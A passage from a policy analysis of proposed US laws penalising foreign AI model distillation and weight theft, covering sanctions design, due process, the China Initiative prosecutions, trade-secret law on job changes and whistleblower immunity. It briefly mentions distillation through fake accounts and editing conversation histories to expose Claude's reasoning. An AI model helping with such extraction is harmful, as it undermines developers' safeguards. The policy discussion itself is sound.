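With these invented numbers, the Senate bill is much better than the House bill's listing provision at deterring a laboratory that has never carried out an attack, but worse at getting one that has to stop. Under the Senate bill, past attacks are already enough for a laboratory to be penalized, so it has less reason to stop. The House provision doesn't count past attacks. If the accusations are right, several of the leading Chinese laboratories have already carried out attacks.

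The Senate approach would also punish distillation with the penalties that might otherwise deter the same company from buying stolen weights. If Congress wants automatic penalties for distillation, it would do better to make only placement on the Entity List automatic.

### Evidence, due process and research

Supporters of both bills point out that an American laboratory can close a fake account but can't punish a foreign competitor for opening it, which is hard to dispute. Just Security argues that only the government can impose consequences serious enough to deter foreign competitors. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, adds that distillation lets Chinese developers get around chip export controls by copying abilities they would otherwise need more chips to train. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Representative Pat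 Harrigan thinks these developers may be choosing to stay six to 12 months behind while spending 5 to 10% as much.

How much distillation contributes is much less certain. Sokhansanj points out that Anthropic attributed 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only 150,000 to DeepSeek, which makes some of China's strongest models. On this view, sanctions may work better as punishment or foreign policy than as a way to stop distillation.

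The critics mostly worry about who would end up on the list. Maldonado, in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports H.R. 8283 but argues that private terms of service, which vary and change often, shouldn't decide who faces federal sanctions. The evidence would probably come largely from the AI companies. Maldonado wants the government to publish a summary of its evidence for each name, and wants explicit protection for academic research, security testing and open-source development.

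The texts of the bills support those worries. Neither definition sets a minimum scale. A graduate student in London who trained a small model on a few thousand of Claude's answers, against the terms of service, could qualify as an attacker, because both bills cover any foreign person who does this, not only those in China or Russia. Commerce would presumably ignore the student, but the BLADE Act sets no standard of proof and requires no hearing before listing. If Commerce did list the student, the President would have to freeze the student's American property or send Congress a waiver. Setting a minimum scale and requiring deliberate account fraud would remove most of this problem with little downside.

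American companies would also face some burdens. Cloud providers would have to screen customers for links to listed laboratories, and businesses that built products on Chinese open models might not know what they could still legally do. Awkwardly, American developers also distil each other's models. Elon Musk acknowledged in court that xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, accuses Washington of a double standard because it defends American laboratories that train on the world's writing.

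IAPS proposes going further than either bill by deeming distillers to have engaged in activity connected to significant trade-secret theft, so that the existing sanctions Act would apply to them. Sokhansanj warns that such a definition could spread into private lawsuits between American competitors. Treating distillation as trade-secret theft would also give competitors less reason to stop at distillation rather than steal the weights.

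A cheaper option is to make distillation harder. Harrigan and George Whitesides have proposed the AI Cyber Defense Act, which would have NIST, a federal standards agency, write voluntary guidance on preventing it. According to Zhou, Anthropic stopped users in October from editing conversation histories in ways that could expose Claude's reasoning. Laboratories could also warn each other about fake accounts, but fear of antitrust law holds them back. Official guidance on what they may share would cost almost nothing and help even if sanctions deterred nobody.

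### The China Initiative

The best evidence of the harm an enforcement campaign can do comes from the China Initiative, which the Justice Department launched on 1 November 2018 to catch people stealing technology for China. The department announced charges against Fujian Jinhua the same day. The campaign didn't raise any maximum sentence, so it is a warning about careless enforcement as much as about severe penalties.

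It did include real espionage cases, such as Xu Yanjun's. But prosecutors increasingly turned to academics who hadn't disclosed Chinese funding or jobs. In December 2021 MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases and found that only about a quarter included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and courts had convicted about a quarter of them. (That last figure makes the campaign look worse than it was, because many defendants were in China and other cases were still pending.)

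Several of the academic cases collapsed:

- Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, was accused in January 2021 of hiding links to China from the Energy Department. Prosecutors dropped the case a year later, after learning that the department hadn't required the disclosures.
- Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee went on trial for fraud in 2021. The jury couldn't agree, and the judge then acquitted him.
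- Franklin Tao of the University of Kansas was convicted in 2022. The trial judge threw out three of the four convictions, and an appeals court reversed the last one in 2024.

Prosecutors did not charge any of the three with stealing secrets. The Justice Department ended the initiative in February 2022. The department's head of national security, Matthew Olsen, said that he had found no racial bias in the prosecutors' decisions but that the initiative had created a harmful perception of bias.

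Far more people were afraid than were charged. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities in the winter of 2021–22. Some 42% were afraid to conduct research in the United States, and 61% had thought about leaving, though they did not necessarily go. An organisation of Asian American scholars helped run the survey, so worried scientists may have been more likely to answer it. Ruixue Jia and colleagues studied how a related campaign by the National Institutes of Health affected life scientists' published work. The output of scientists with collaborators in China fell relative to that of scientists with collaborators elsewhere abroad, especially when measured by citations.

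AI laboratories are more exposed than most employers to losing researchers from China over clumsy investigations. MacroPolo, a think tank, estimated that 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States. A researcher who leaves because of such an investigation legally takes years of know-how along, which could easily be worth more to a Chinese laboratory than weights that will be out of date in a year.

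### People who change jobs

Heavier penalties also frighten honest engineers who move to a competitor. Almost anyone who has worked somewhere for years has an old work file on a personal laptop. Section 1832 requires intent, so an innocent engineer should win at trial, but an engineer facing 20 years in prison has more reason to plead guilty to a lesser charge than one facing ten.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act limits this danger in civil cases. A judge can't use it to ban someone from taking a job, and can restrict the new job only on evidence of a threatened theft, not merely because of what the person knows. Some state courts have let employers block a move on the theory that the worker would inevitably use the old employer's secrets. Andrea Contigiani, David Hsu and Iwan Barankay found that innovation, as measured by patents, suffered when states adopted that rule. But Png found that trade-secret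 laws were associated with more research spending at larger companies, so the effect probably depends on whether a law targets theft or job changes. A penalty reserved for copying weights would interfere with very few job changes, because hardly anyone has an innocent reason to take a terabyte file home.

### Whistleblowers

Reporting a dangerous model may require disclosing trade secrets. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b), people aren't liable under federal or state trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They can also include it in a court filing under seal. An employer that leaves notice of this immunity out of an employee's confidentiality agreement can't collect exemplary damages or legal fees from that employee.

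The protection doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or outside safety researchers. It applies only when someone suspects a violation of law, and a reckless decision about an AI model may be legal. Claiming it may not end a lawsuit quickly either. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an employee who had given company documents to a lawyer claimed the immunity, but a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case before hearing more about what the employee had taken and why.

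Longer sentences and larger damages make those uncertainties more frightening for whistleblowers. Because the immunity applies only to trade-secret law, it wouldn't automatically protect them from an export charge or a new offence of copying or publishing weights. A bill that creates such an offence should include its own immunity, and extend it to confidential reports of serious danger even when no law has been broken. This would do very little to protect thieves, since a whistleblower can nearly always make the case with test results and internal messages, without taking the model.
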